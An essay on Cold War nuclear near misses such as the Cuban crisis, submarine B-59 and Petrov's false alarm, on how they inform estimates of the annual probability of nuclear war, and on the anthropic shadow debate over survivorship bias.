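# Nuclear near misses as evidence about the risk of technological catastrophe

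## The Cold War near misses and what is known about them

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. Since then, early-warning computers have reported attacks that nobody had launched, the United States and the Soviet Union have come close to open fighting over Cuba, and officers holding nuclear weapons have wrongly believed that a war had begun. An incident like these, which could have led to a catastrophe but did not, is called a near miss or close call.

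People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some take the number of incidents as a sign that nuclear war was often one mistake away and was avoided by luck. Others see so many incidents without a war as a sign that the precautions work. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* makes a more modest claim, that nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. It adds that historians still disagree about why the First World War happened, even with millions of pages to read.

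The words "could have led" make the definition broad, since they set no minimum probability. Chatham House (2022), the London foreign-affairs institute, noted that there is much debate over what counts as a near miss and whether particular cases were close at all.

Nuclear near misses can arise from deliberate escalation or from false alarms and accidents. In deliberate escalation, leaders in a crisis choose each step, knowing that the other side may answer with nuclear weapons. In a false alarm or an accident, nobody chooses war, but a faulty sensor, a misread signal or an unauthorised act makes it look as if one has started, or sets off a weapon. A false alarm can also happen while leaders are deliberately escalating a crisis. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it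 and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault sounded the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed interceptors into the air. The pilots believed that a nuclear war was starting, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tells the story in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). An officer stopped them before take-off by driving onto the runway and flashing his car's lights. Sagan worried that one of the interceptors might shoot down an American bomber, which would have been less serious than an attack on the Soviet Union.

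### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The crisis began when American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba in mid-October 1962. President John F. Kennedy could have ordered an airstrike followed by an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October. The two governments reached a settlement within a week, partly through private talks between Kennedy's brother Robert and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

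Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at "between one in three and even", which Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, calls sobering even if it was too pessimistic. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, made the estimate public in a 1965 biography. It is one man's impression of the chance of war, which might not have been nuclear. Kennedy also lacked some facts that would have raised his estimate and others that would have lowered it. He did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, short-range arms for use against ships and landing troops. Nor could he know how much the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared a nuclear war. In an interview, Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko said that Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro raised the idea of a nuclear strike on 26 October, and talked about it for days.

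Radchenko thinks it very unlikely that either leader would have ordered a first strike. The danger then lay lower in the chain of command, with Issa Pliyev, the general in charge of the Soviet troops in Cuba, who might have fired tactical nuclear weapons at the Americans if they had invaded. The argument that he could have done so without asking Moscow rests on draft instructions dated 8 September 1962, which nobody signed or sent. On 22 October Moscow forbade him to use any nuclear weapon. In the 2024 interview Radchenko described this order as withdrawing an authority that Pliyev already had. In a later essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he concluded that Pliyev probably never had it. Since one specialist has described the same order both ways, the record is too thin to support a precise probability.

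American documents on the Cuban missile crisis are plentiful. On the Soviet side, historians have incomplete notes of the leadership's meetings, many memoirs, and the military files that Moscow chooses to release. The Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink* collects more than 30 military documents released in May 2022.

### Submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo that the U.S. Navy did not know about. According to the National Security Archive (2012), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. On 24 October the Americans set out a procedure for signalling submarines to surface by dropping four or five harmless explosive charges, and the State Department sent it to Moscow. The Soviet captains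 later said they never received it. So when American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near submarine B-59 on 27 October, its crew had little way to tell a signal from an attack.

American deck logs confirm the chase and the surfacing. The only accounts of what happened on board come from the memories of Soviet sailors, and they conflict.

In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, Orlov, who headed the radio-intercept team on the submarine B-59, recalled that the compartments were at 45 to 50 °C, men were fainting, and the batteries were almost flat. After about four hours of this, and one explosion stronger than the rest, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper. He ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff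 of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, B-4, and did not witness the incident, put the dangerous moment later, at night and on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022) published the account he gave its researcher Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012. In his telling, Savitsky came up to the conning tower amid searchlights and gunfire from low-flying aircraft, thought the war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called the captain back and calmed him down. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

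Arkhipov, the one witness who did see it, was evasive. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, he also placed the encounter on the surface. By his account, the searchlights blinded the captain, who physically could not give an order, and when he could see again it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov mentioned an emergency dive only as something that could have happened, and said that after one nobody would have doubted that this was war. He left out his own part. He also had a motive to play down the danger, because he was angry that a newspaper had exposed the episode in 1995, and he called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces.

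Savranskaya, who has done more than anyone to gather this testimony, concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) that bad communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once. Two other crew members, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, later joined Orlov and Ketov in saying that Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo. Their agreement is some evidence that he did, but it is weaker than four independent accounts would be, because Orlov's story had been in print for years before most of the others spoke. None of the accounts from Orlov, Ketov and Arkhipov describes the vote central to popular versions of the story, in which Arkhipov was the only one of three officers to vote no.

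The available documents do not settle what happened on B-59. A report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention an incident on the submarine. The National Security Archive infers that they were hiding it, but the omission is equally consistent with their having thought it minor. Radchenko looked for the story in the 2022 files, found nothing, and rightly added that this proves nothing. He cites with approval another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". The historian Serhii Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, instead tells the surface version and credits the world's survival to "sheer luck". Russian papers on Operation Kama, the submarines' mission, might narrow this disagreement, but Moscow had still not declassified them in October 2022. Even if a torpedo had hit its target, Kennedy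 would still have had to decide how to respond.

### Petrov and the Oko warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The computers showed one missile on its way from the United States, then four more. Tensions were already high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not yet trust the new system. Investigators later traced the error to a rare alignment of the satellites with sunlight on high clouds.

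Petrov could not launch missiles himself; his job was to pass warnings up the chain of command. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, counts at least three layers of assessment and decision above the satellite command centre, and holds that Soviet leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If he is right, Petrov's superiors would most likely have stopped a mistaken report from leading to a launch. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, argued that Soviet commanders expected an attack in 1983, and that leaders with a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. Russia's mission to the United Nations supported Podvig's view in 2006, when it said that neither Russia nor the United States would consider a launch based on data from a single system, although it could hardly have said anything else about Russia's own arsenal.

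Accounts of Petrov's false alarm come mostly from his own interviews and from Yuri Votintsev, the general who commanded Soviet missile defence and made the incident public in the 1990s. They differ on whether Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false or told them nothing. Petrov recalled being reprimanded for not recording the incident in the war diary, so the most useful document may never have existed. Radchenko finds the evidence here "a little bit unreliable" too.

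### Narrow escapes or ordinary caution

Sagan's book tests two theories about dangerous technology. High reliability theory holds that good design, back-ups and training can make an organisation safe enough. Normal accident theory holds that in a complex system whose parts quickly affect one another, some accidents will happen whatever the managers do. Although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seems to support high reliability theory, Sagan argued that in the incidents he studied, safeguards had often failed to stop the trouble, and individual good sense or luck had stopped it instead. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002, similarly concluded that people had repeatedly prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol, and that the world had been lucky.

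The French strategist Bruno Tertrais rejects this. His *"On the brink"—really?* (2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that none came really close. He argues that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that luck is the wrong explanation.

Both camps agree that people stopped these incidents, but they disagree about how reliably people would do so again. If nearly any officer in Petrov's position would have waited, his caution was a feature of the Soviet system. Otherwise, the world was lucky that he was on duty. Petrov leaned towards luck. He said that his colleagues, professional soldiers with purely military training, would have reported a launch. This is only his opinion, but few people were better placed to judge. Tertrais's case is strongest for technical false alarms, where several further checks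 remained. It is weaker for October 1962, when neither side knew what weapons the other had in the area or what its junior commanders might do.

### How the record gets selected

Secrecy hides some incidents, so the known cases are not a random sample. The Soviet submarine commanders tried for almost 40 years to keep the events on B-59 quiet. Drollette's *Introduction* (2023) to a special issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reports that the Pentagon officially recognises 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons, but that the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds. Lewis and colleagues left such accidents out of their count, and warned against taking reassurance from the lack of known incidents in China and North Korea.

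Accounts of the cases that become public change as they are retold. In June 2002 Isachenkov, in *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis*, reported for the Associated Press that the captain of B-59 had ordered the nuclear torpedo armed and then controlled his own anger. By an anniversary conference in Havana that October, Arkhipov was getting the credit. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quoted the director of the National Security Archive as saying, "A guy named Arkhipov saved the world." The headline of Space Daily's *The Soviet naval officer who refused to fire his nuclear torpedo* (2026) described Arkhipov as the reason most people alive today exist. Radchenko admits that historians have incentives to emphasize the danger, since drama attracts readers and warning the public feels responsible. Campaigners have incentives too, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls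 with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) lists incidents in support of taking missiles off high alert.

Secrecy makes incidents look rarer than they were, while dramatisation makes the known ones look closer to war than they were. These distortions do not simply cancel, so anyone estimating risk from the record has to correct for each separately.

### Bayes's rule and survivorship bias

Petrov's reasoning shows how evidence should move a probability. Suppose that an officer, on first seeing the alarm, thinks an attack and a malfunction equally likely. That is his *prior*, the probability he gives a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account, and as odds it is 1 to 1. He then notices that there are only five missiles. Say that a real attack would look this small one time in 50, and a malfunction one time in two. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is on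 one hypothesis than on the other, here 1/50 divided by 1/2, or 1/25. Bayes's rule combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an attack fall to 1 to 25, a *posterior* probability of about 4%. The numbers are invented, but the rule is general, and it also applies to evidence that should not change the estimate. Soviet ground radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, so in the first minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were coming. The blank screen therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was no reason for an officer to feel reassured. Similarly, a near miss that ended well is evidence that the danger was small only to the extent that this ending was more probable if the danger was small than if it was large.

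Survivorship bias is a different problem. If 100 fishing boats each meet one bad storm and 30 sink, an inspector who interviews every returning captain will hear 70 truthful reports of survival. If he concludes from these that storms do not sink boats, he is wrong because his sample leaves out the boats that sank. He can correct the error by checking the harbour's list of departures. Nuclear history offers no similar check, because there is only one world to observe. The debate over the "anthropic shadow" is about whether the survivors in that world are bound to underestimate the danger they came through.

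## Turning near misses into a probability of nuclear war

The simplest estimate ignores near misses altogether and uses only the 81 years since Nagasaki without nuclear use in war. No wars in 81 years does not mean no chance of war, so getting a number out of this record takes a prior for *p*, the chance of nuclear war in any one year. A *uniform prior* treats every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. If *p* never changes and the years are independent, the chance of 81 peaceful years is (1 − p)^81, and Bayes's rule gives an average value for *p* of

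1 / (81 + 2) = 1/83, or about 1.2% a year

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (s + 1)/(n + 2) after it has happened s times in n trials.

With the same evidence, other priors give quite different answers. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%, gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year. A prior that spreads belief evenly over powers of ten, from one in a million to certainty, gives about 0.14% a year. The highest of these estimates is almost nine times the lowest.

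The prior matters so much because a record with no nuclear wars can only rule out high annual probabilities. If the annual probability were 5%, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be below 2%. At 1% it would be 44%, at 0.1% it would be 92%, and at 0.01% it would be 99%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 5%, but it barely helps to choose between 0.1% and 0.01%. The uniform prior also starts from an average of 50% a year, which hardly anyone believes.

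Counting the Second World War as a nuclear war does not help much in estimating the probability of another. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) calculates that one nuclear war in 72 years would mean an annual rate of 1 in 72, but rejects that figure. The United States invented the bomb during that war and used it when nobody could retaliate in kind, and neither can happen again.

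### Separating incidents from escalation

Near misses seem to offer more data than wars do. A war needs an incident to begin and then to escalate, so the annual risk is the incident rate *r* times the escalation probability *e*. The calculation that follows is the author's own, not a published estimate. It assumes at most one incident a year, which means treating the whole Cuban crisis as one, and it gives both *r* and *e* a uniform prior. After *k* incidents in *N* years and no war, the averages are

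r = (k + 1)/(N + 2)  and  e = 1/(k + 2)

In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* (2022), Peter Wildeford counts ten accidental incidents that had some real chance of ending in a nuclear exchange. Ten incidents in 81 years give *r* = 11/83, or 13.3%, and *e* = 1/12, or 8.3%. Their product is 1.1% a year, almost the same as the estimate from the uniform prior, which didn't use near misses.

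The number of incidents, k, can at most double the estimate, from 0.6% to 1.2%. Multiplying the two formulas gives 1/(N + 2) × (k + 1)/(k + 2), and the second fraction ranges only from one half, when there are no incidents, to almost one, when there are very many. Each extra incident raises the estimated frequency of incidents, but because it did not escalate, it also lowers the estimated chance that an incident will escalate. These effects nearly cancel.

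If an archive reveals an eleventh near miss in a year that had seemed quiet, the estimate rises from 1.10% to 1.11%. If instead the world survives one more year, with a near miss in it, the estimate falls to just under 1.10% because the year adds another survival. It would have fallen a little further if the year had been quiet. On these priors, whether a survived near miss is good or bad news depends on what one compares it with, and the estimate changes only slightly either way.

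Secrecy therefore has little effect on this particular estimate, since twenty incidents instead of ten would give 1.15%. The count matters a great deal, however, to someone who has a fixed view of *e* from studying the incidents themselves. If a historian is sure that a typical incident had a 2% chance of escalating, ten incidents imply an annual risk of 0.27% and twenty imply 0.51%. The count has this effect only because the 2% came from evidence other than the count. The estimate of risk therefore depends mostly on evidence about how close each incident came to nuclear war, but that evidence is thin and specialists disagree about it.

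### Galef's puzzle

In December 2021, Julia Galef, who hosted the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, told the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, that she would have put the chance of war at perhaps 25% in many of the near misses. Together, though, such estimates make it surprising that no war happened, and this made her doubt her ability to judge the individual cases. Ord agreed that very large totals suggest that something is wrong with the estimates. He added that people had written very little about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes are already known.

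If ten independent incidents each had a 25% chance of escalating, the chance that none would escalate was 0.75^10, or 5.6%. That is unlikely, but it doesn't refute the 25% figure unless another value explains the record better. At 2% each, the chance that none would escalate was 82%. Someone who initially thought the two values equally likely should now give the 25% figure only about a 6% chance of being correct, and their average estimate of *e*, the chance that an incident escalates, should fall from 13.5% to 3.5%.

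Survival does much less to separate low values from even lower ones. Starting from even odds between 2% and 0.2%, the same ten survivals leave 45% on the higher value. Nor does survival tell against a single very dangerous case. If one incident had a 25% chance of escalating and the other nine had 1% each, the chance of coming through all ten was 69%. So it is consistent to believe that the Cuban crisis had a one-in-four chance of ending in nuclear war. It is much harder to believe that about most of the ten. (All of this treats survival as ordinary evidence, and some philosophers object that survivors could not have observed anything else.)

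### Incidents that depend on each other

The 5.6% figure assumes the incidents were independent, but they weren't. The false alarm at Duluth and the events on submarine B-59 happened within days of each other, under the same two leaders, who both badly wanted to avoid war. If their caution prevented war that week, surviving several incidents shows little more than surviving one would.

A rough way to allow for dependence between incidents is to count independent episodes instead. If the ten incidents amount to four episodes, each with a 25% risk of war, the chance of avoiding war throughout rises from 5.6% to 32%. Someone who began with even odds between a 25% risk and a 2% risk would then assign about 26% probability to the higher one, instead of 6%. In the extreme case where one shared cause decided all ten outcomes, that probability would be 43%. Dependence therefore makes the peaceful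 record less reassuring than it looks from a simple count, and makes Galef's original guesses easier to defend.

An incident can also affect later ones. Some near misses lead to repairs and new procedures that make the next incident less dangerous. In a survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), roughly 15% of participants would lower their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe if they learned that a weapon was going to explode by accident before 2030, because the shock might prompt governments to act. But survival can also breed complacency. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites NASA, whose officials grew more relaxed about small design flaws with every successful shuttle flight until *Challenger* was lost.

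### Published estimates

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, published an early model in 2008. It estimates the annual probability of a war like the one feared in 1962 by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Baum and colleagues list his estimates: a 6% chance per year of an event that could start such a crisis, a one-in-three chance that the crisis follows, a 10 to 50% chance that somebody then uses a nuclear weapon, and a 10 to 50% chance that this grows into full-scale war. The result is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The figures for the first two steps come from the historical record, though from only three starting events. There is no historical basis for the figures for the last two steps, and the range in the result comes entirely from the uncertainty in those two.

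*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a narrower danger, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to this outcome. In the American system, officers first confer about a signal from the sensors. If it still looks real, they call a threat assessment conference, and if confidence is high, they call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. From 1977 to 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 of the initial conferences a year. They held no threat assessment conferences in four of those seven years and two in each of the other three.

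For the later steps, where no failure had occurred, Barrett and colleagues used the same uniform prior as above. Their median estimate was 0.9% a year and their mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median drops to 0.3%. The trade-off between *r* and *e* appears here too. When the researchers assumed that false alarms had been rarer all along, the estimated risk fell by less than the alarms did, because fewer alarms also meant fewer tests that the system had survived. This result concerns only what can be inferred from the past record, so reducing false alarms in future could still be worthwhile.

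In 2018 Baum and colleagues extended the approach to 14 routes to nuclear war and compiled 60 historical incidents. They declined to give a probability, saying that it would take considerable guesswork and that experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. This seems reasonable, since the number of incidents alone does little to establish the probability.

Wildeford guessed that there was about a 28% chance of another accidental incident between 2022 and 2032, a 5% chance that it would escalate, and a 2% chance of an accidental nuclear exchange in the decade. Multiplying the first two figures gives 1.4%, and part of the gap may come from the possibility of more than one incident. A 28% chance of at least one incident corresponds to an average of 0.33 incidents, which gives 1.6%, or 2% after rounding. His 5% comes from the rule of succession with a starting guess of about 10%,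 which gives 1/21 after ten incidents without escalation. A uniform prior would give 1/12, so his choice of prior nearly halves the estimate. Nuño Sempere, commenting on the post, thought that even 10% was a rather high starting point.

In 2019, the research organisation Rethink Priorities averaged several estimates to get an annual probability of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. For any nuclear war, it used the historical base rate (1.4%), a 2008 survey about wars killing at least a million people (0.39%), a 2005 survey about any nuclear attack (2.2%) and a set of forecasts made in 2018 (0.40%). These figures do not measure the same event. For the United States and Russia, the inputs were 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01%, so their simple average mostly reflects the largest. A geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same in either direction,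 would give 0.13%.

Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert estimated 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Participants spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires. However, the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mostly from questions that resolve within six months, and nobody has been able to check their accuracy on anything like this.

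Newer work has measured the disagreement more than it has reduced it. In workshops for the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts considered imaginary crises that had already killed 25 people and estimated the chance of each step of further escalation, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. The organisers found extraordinary disagreement, including over how the crises would escalate. They also cite eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London within a month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Forecasters normally improve by checking their estimates against events, but the organisers point out that this would require many nuclear attacks and near misses.

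More recently, the physicist David Gross told Live Science that the risk is about 1 in 50 a year, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. He cited the war in Europe and strikes on Iran, among other things, and called the estimate crude. He translated it into roughly 35 years, which is when the chance of war would reach one half, while the average wait would be 50 years. His estimate is better read as an informed person's worry than as a measurement.

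Put on an annual scale, the estimates look like this:

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
| Rethink Priorities, 2019 | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Wildeford, 2022 | Accidental nuclear exchange | about 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024, experts | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
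| Williams and colleagues, 2024, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |
| Gross, via Particle.news | Nuclear war | about 2% |

Many of these estimates fall between 0.1% and 1%. Simon Beard, writing for CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, compared four estimates and concluded that the risk is probably around 0.1% a year and could be considerably higher. The similar figures are not independent agreement, because some estimates use others as inputs. Barrett's model takes its crisis frequency from Hellman and its terrorism figures from the 2005 survey, and Rethink Priorities averages in both Barrett's result and that same survey. The estimates also cover different events. A single weapon fired at a warship would count as nuclear use but would kill far fewer than 10 million people.

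### A rate that keeps changing

Every calculation so far that uses one value of *r* assumes that the yearly chance of an incident is the same in 2026 as it was in 1962. Wildeford argues that it has fallen, and he credits better warning technology, smaller arsenals and the end of the Cold War. None of his ten incidents is later than 1995. An *r* of 13.3% a year would imply a 76% chance of at least one incident in a decade, far above his estimate of 28%. His figure is close to the 26% that the rule of succession gives when applied only to the 27 years from 1995 to 2022, which had no known incidents. Starting the count just after the last known incident makes the recent period look safer than it otherwise would, though. Secrecy may also hide later incidents, as well as any in the other nuclear states, which his list leaves out. One commenter argued that China's move towards launching on warning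 of an attack raises the risk of an accident by at least half.

Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, also thinks the annual risk fell after 1990, but suspects it has since risen again. Accurate missiles launched from submarines close to shore can reach most silos in 7 to 13 minutes, which leaves leaders less time to check whether an alarm is false.

The risk can also jump within months. The Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that American intelligence, in autumn 2022, saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. For the same year, the forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 0.35%. Both figures can be reasonable, because the first assumes the encirclement and covers any nuclear use, but an annual average hides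 how much the risk can vary within the year. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance by 2030 and said that an invasion would more than double the risk of a catastrophe.

Baum and colleagues explain that tension makes incidents more frequent and each one more likely to escalate. Suppose that one year in ten is tense, with a 50% chance of an incident and a 10% chance that it escalates, while in calm years the chances are 9% and 1%. The risk is then 5% in a tense year and 0.09% in a calm one. The average is about 0.6% a year, which is far too low for a tense year and far too high for a calm one. Tense years account for 86% of the total risk, so anyone who estimated *e* from false alarms in calm years would miss most of it.

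The long-run risk also depends on whether the annual rate changes. Rendall thinks the annual risk is probably nearer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and argues that without radical change nuclear war will eventually happen. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 63%. But if the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the chance of one ever happening would be only about 14%. Rendall's conclusion holds only if the risk doesn't keep shrinking towards zero, and 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with either a steady or a shrinking risk.

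## Whether having survived hides the true risk

The calculations so far treat 81 years without nuclear war as ordinary evidence about the risk. Some people think survivors cannot use their own history in this way. Their argument has three steps:

1. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to find it in the record.
2. So survivors will, on average, find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would produce.
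3. So survivors who estimate the risk from their past will underestimate it.

The *anthropic shadow* is the set of catastrophes that nobody could find in their own past, and people also use the name for the claim in step 3. The supposed bias is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. The first two steps are sound, so the dispute is about whether the third follows from them.

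### The original argument

The term comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The paper starts with a single very destructive event, such as a supervolcanic eruption, which happens with probability P in some period and which humanity survives with probability Q. For people alive afterwards, the probability that the event happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose an event had probability P of happening, and people had probability Q of surviving it if it did. Given that people are alive, the probability that it happened is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The denominator covers both ways people could still be alive, since either the event never happened (1 − P) or it happened and they survived (PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance was 1/2, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people in this position would underestimate the danger by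 a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they infer that history should give no confidence at all about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

"Anthropic Shadow" is mainly about natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, whose frequency geologists estimate from craters and ash. It lists nuclear war among the man-made dangers, but says the distant past is generally little help in estimating those. Others have since applied its argument that having survived can hide the true risk to the Cold War.

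The formula is correct, but it gives the chance of finding a catastrophe in the past when P is already known. Someone estimating a risk knows the past and wants to find P.

Jonas Moss, in a comment on *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), made a good case that survivors should still correct for the bias. If someone showed you the history of a world after discarding every world that ended in disaster, the fact that yours avoided disaster would tell you nothing about how safe worlds are, because you were bound to see one that had survived. Moss argued that living people are always in this position, because they will never find themselves in a world without people. They should therefore take their survival as given and learn nothing from it.

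### Why survival is still evidence

In *Anthropics made easy?*, Stuart Armstrong asked seven people at or around an effective altruism conference whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. He thinks it is, and that five of them got it wrong. He blames the true but irrelevant observation that if people are having this conversation, humanity survived, however dangerous the Cold War was. That observation is about the probability of survival given that somebody is around to talk, but the question was about the probability that the Cold War was safe given survival, which is higher, by Bayes's rule, than it would be without knowing that humanity survived.

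Taking survival into account can greatly lower an estimate of the risk. Suppose that the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that the two were equally likely at the start. The expected risk was then 54.5%. Humanity had a 1% chance of surviving in the dangerous case and a 90% chance in the safer one, so survival makes the odds 90 to 1 in favour of the safer one. The expected risk of another such crisis falls from 54.5% to about 11%, which is still high.

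Moss's position also leads to bad decisions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If survival carried no information, the player should have no preference between the guns for a second round. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 1 in 2 chance of living through both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because switching guarantees one shot with the deadly gun. Moss accepted the point and withdrew his argument, though he remained uncomfortable with pretending that anyone could have observed their own non-existence.

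I think the intuition that survival teaches nothing comes mostly from cases where the risk was already known. The blogger Dynomight (2024) showed this with two more revolver games in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*. In the first, a dinner guest's revolver is either fully loaded or empty. A guest who pulls the trigger and lives knows that it's empty, and should accept a bet that pays $40 if it is. In the second, every revolver has bullets in half its chambers. The guest knew this beforehand and learns nothing by living, so the same bet now has even odds of winning $40 or losing $60, and the guest should refuse. Death doesn't explain the difference, because the right choices would be the same if the guests fired into the floor and went home when the gun went off.

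How much a record of survival should lower an estimate of the risk depends on how confident the estimate was to begin with. Dynomight starts with an average guess of 1% a year in 1962 and adds 62 years without nuclear war. If the initial guess was tightly bunched around 1%, it falls only to 0.986%. If it was spread over a wide range, it falls to 0.637%. Nobody has good grounds for the confident guess, because the causes of nuclear war are too complicated. People who dismiss a daredevil's safety record by saying that a dead daredevil couldn't boast may have strong prior reasons to think the stunt is dangerous, which can be reasonable but has nothing to do with selection effects.

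### The Martian observer

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the most careful reply to the original paper in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He imagines Jack, who lives after many generations of people. Before each generation, there was some chance P of a supervolcanic eruption. Jack knows the chance Q that life survives an eruption, but he doesn't know P. Jack wants to work out P from the geological record, which shows that eruptions came before a certain fraction of the generations.

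Life's long survival is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that life survived, Jack has probably found fewer eruptions than P would normally produce, which suggests that P is higher than the observed frequency. Thomas shows that these two considerations cancel, so Jack should use the observed frequency as his estimate of P. Thomas thinks that people who believe in the anthropic shadow noticed the second consideration but overlooked the first.

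The following example of the cancellation uses numbers that are not Thomas's. Suppose Q is 0.1, and Jack finds 2 eruptions in 22 generations, a frequency of 1/11. He is deciding whether P is 1/11 or 1/2. Given survival, finding only 2 eruptions favours P = 1/2 by about 15 to 1, which is the effect of the shadow. But surviving all 22 generations was about 79,000 times more probable if P was 1/11. The overall odds are therefore roughly 5,000 to 1 for 1/11. Someone deciding whether a coin's chance of heads was 1/11 or 1/2 would get exactly the same odds from 2 heads in 22 tosses.

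Thomas then introduces Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose planet has no eruptions. Jill would have been around to notice if life on Earth had died out, so she can treat Earth's survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything that Jill knows about Earth. They then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. If Jill should think fatal eruptions are rare, so should Jack. It doesn't matter that Jack could not have observed life on Earth dying out, because people should judge by the evidence they have.

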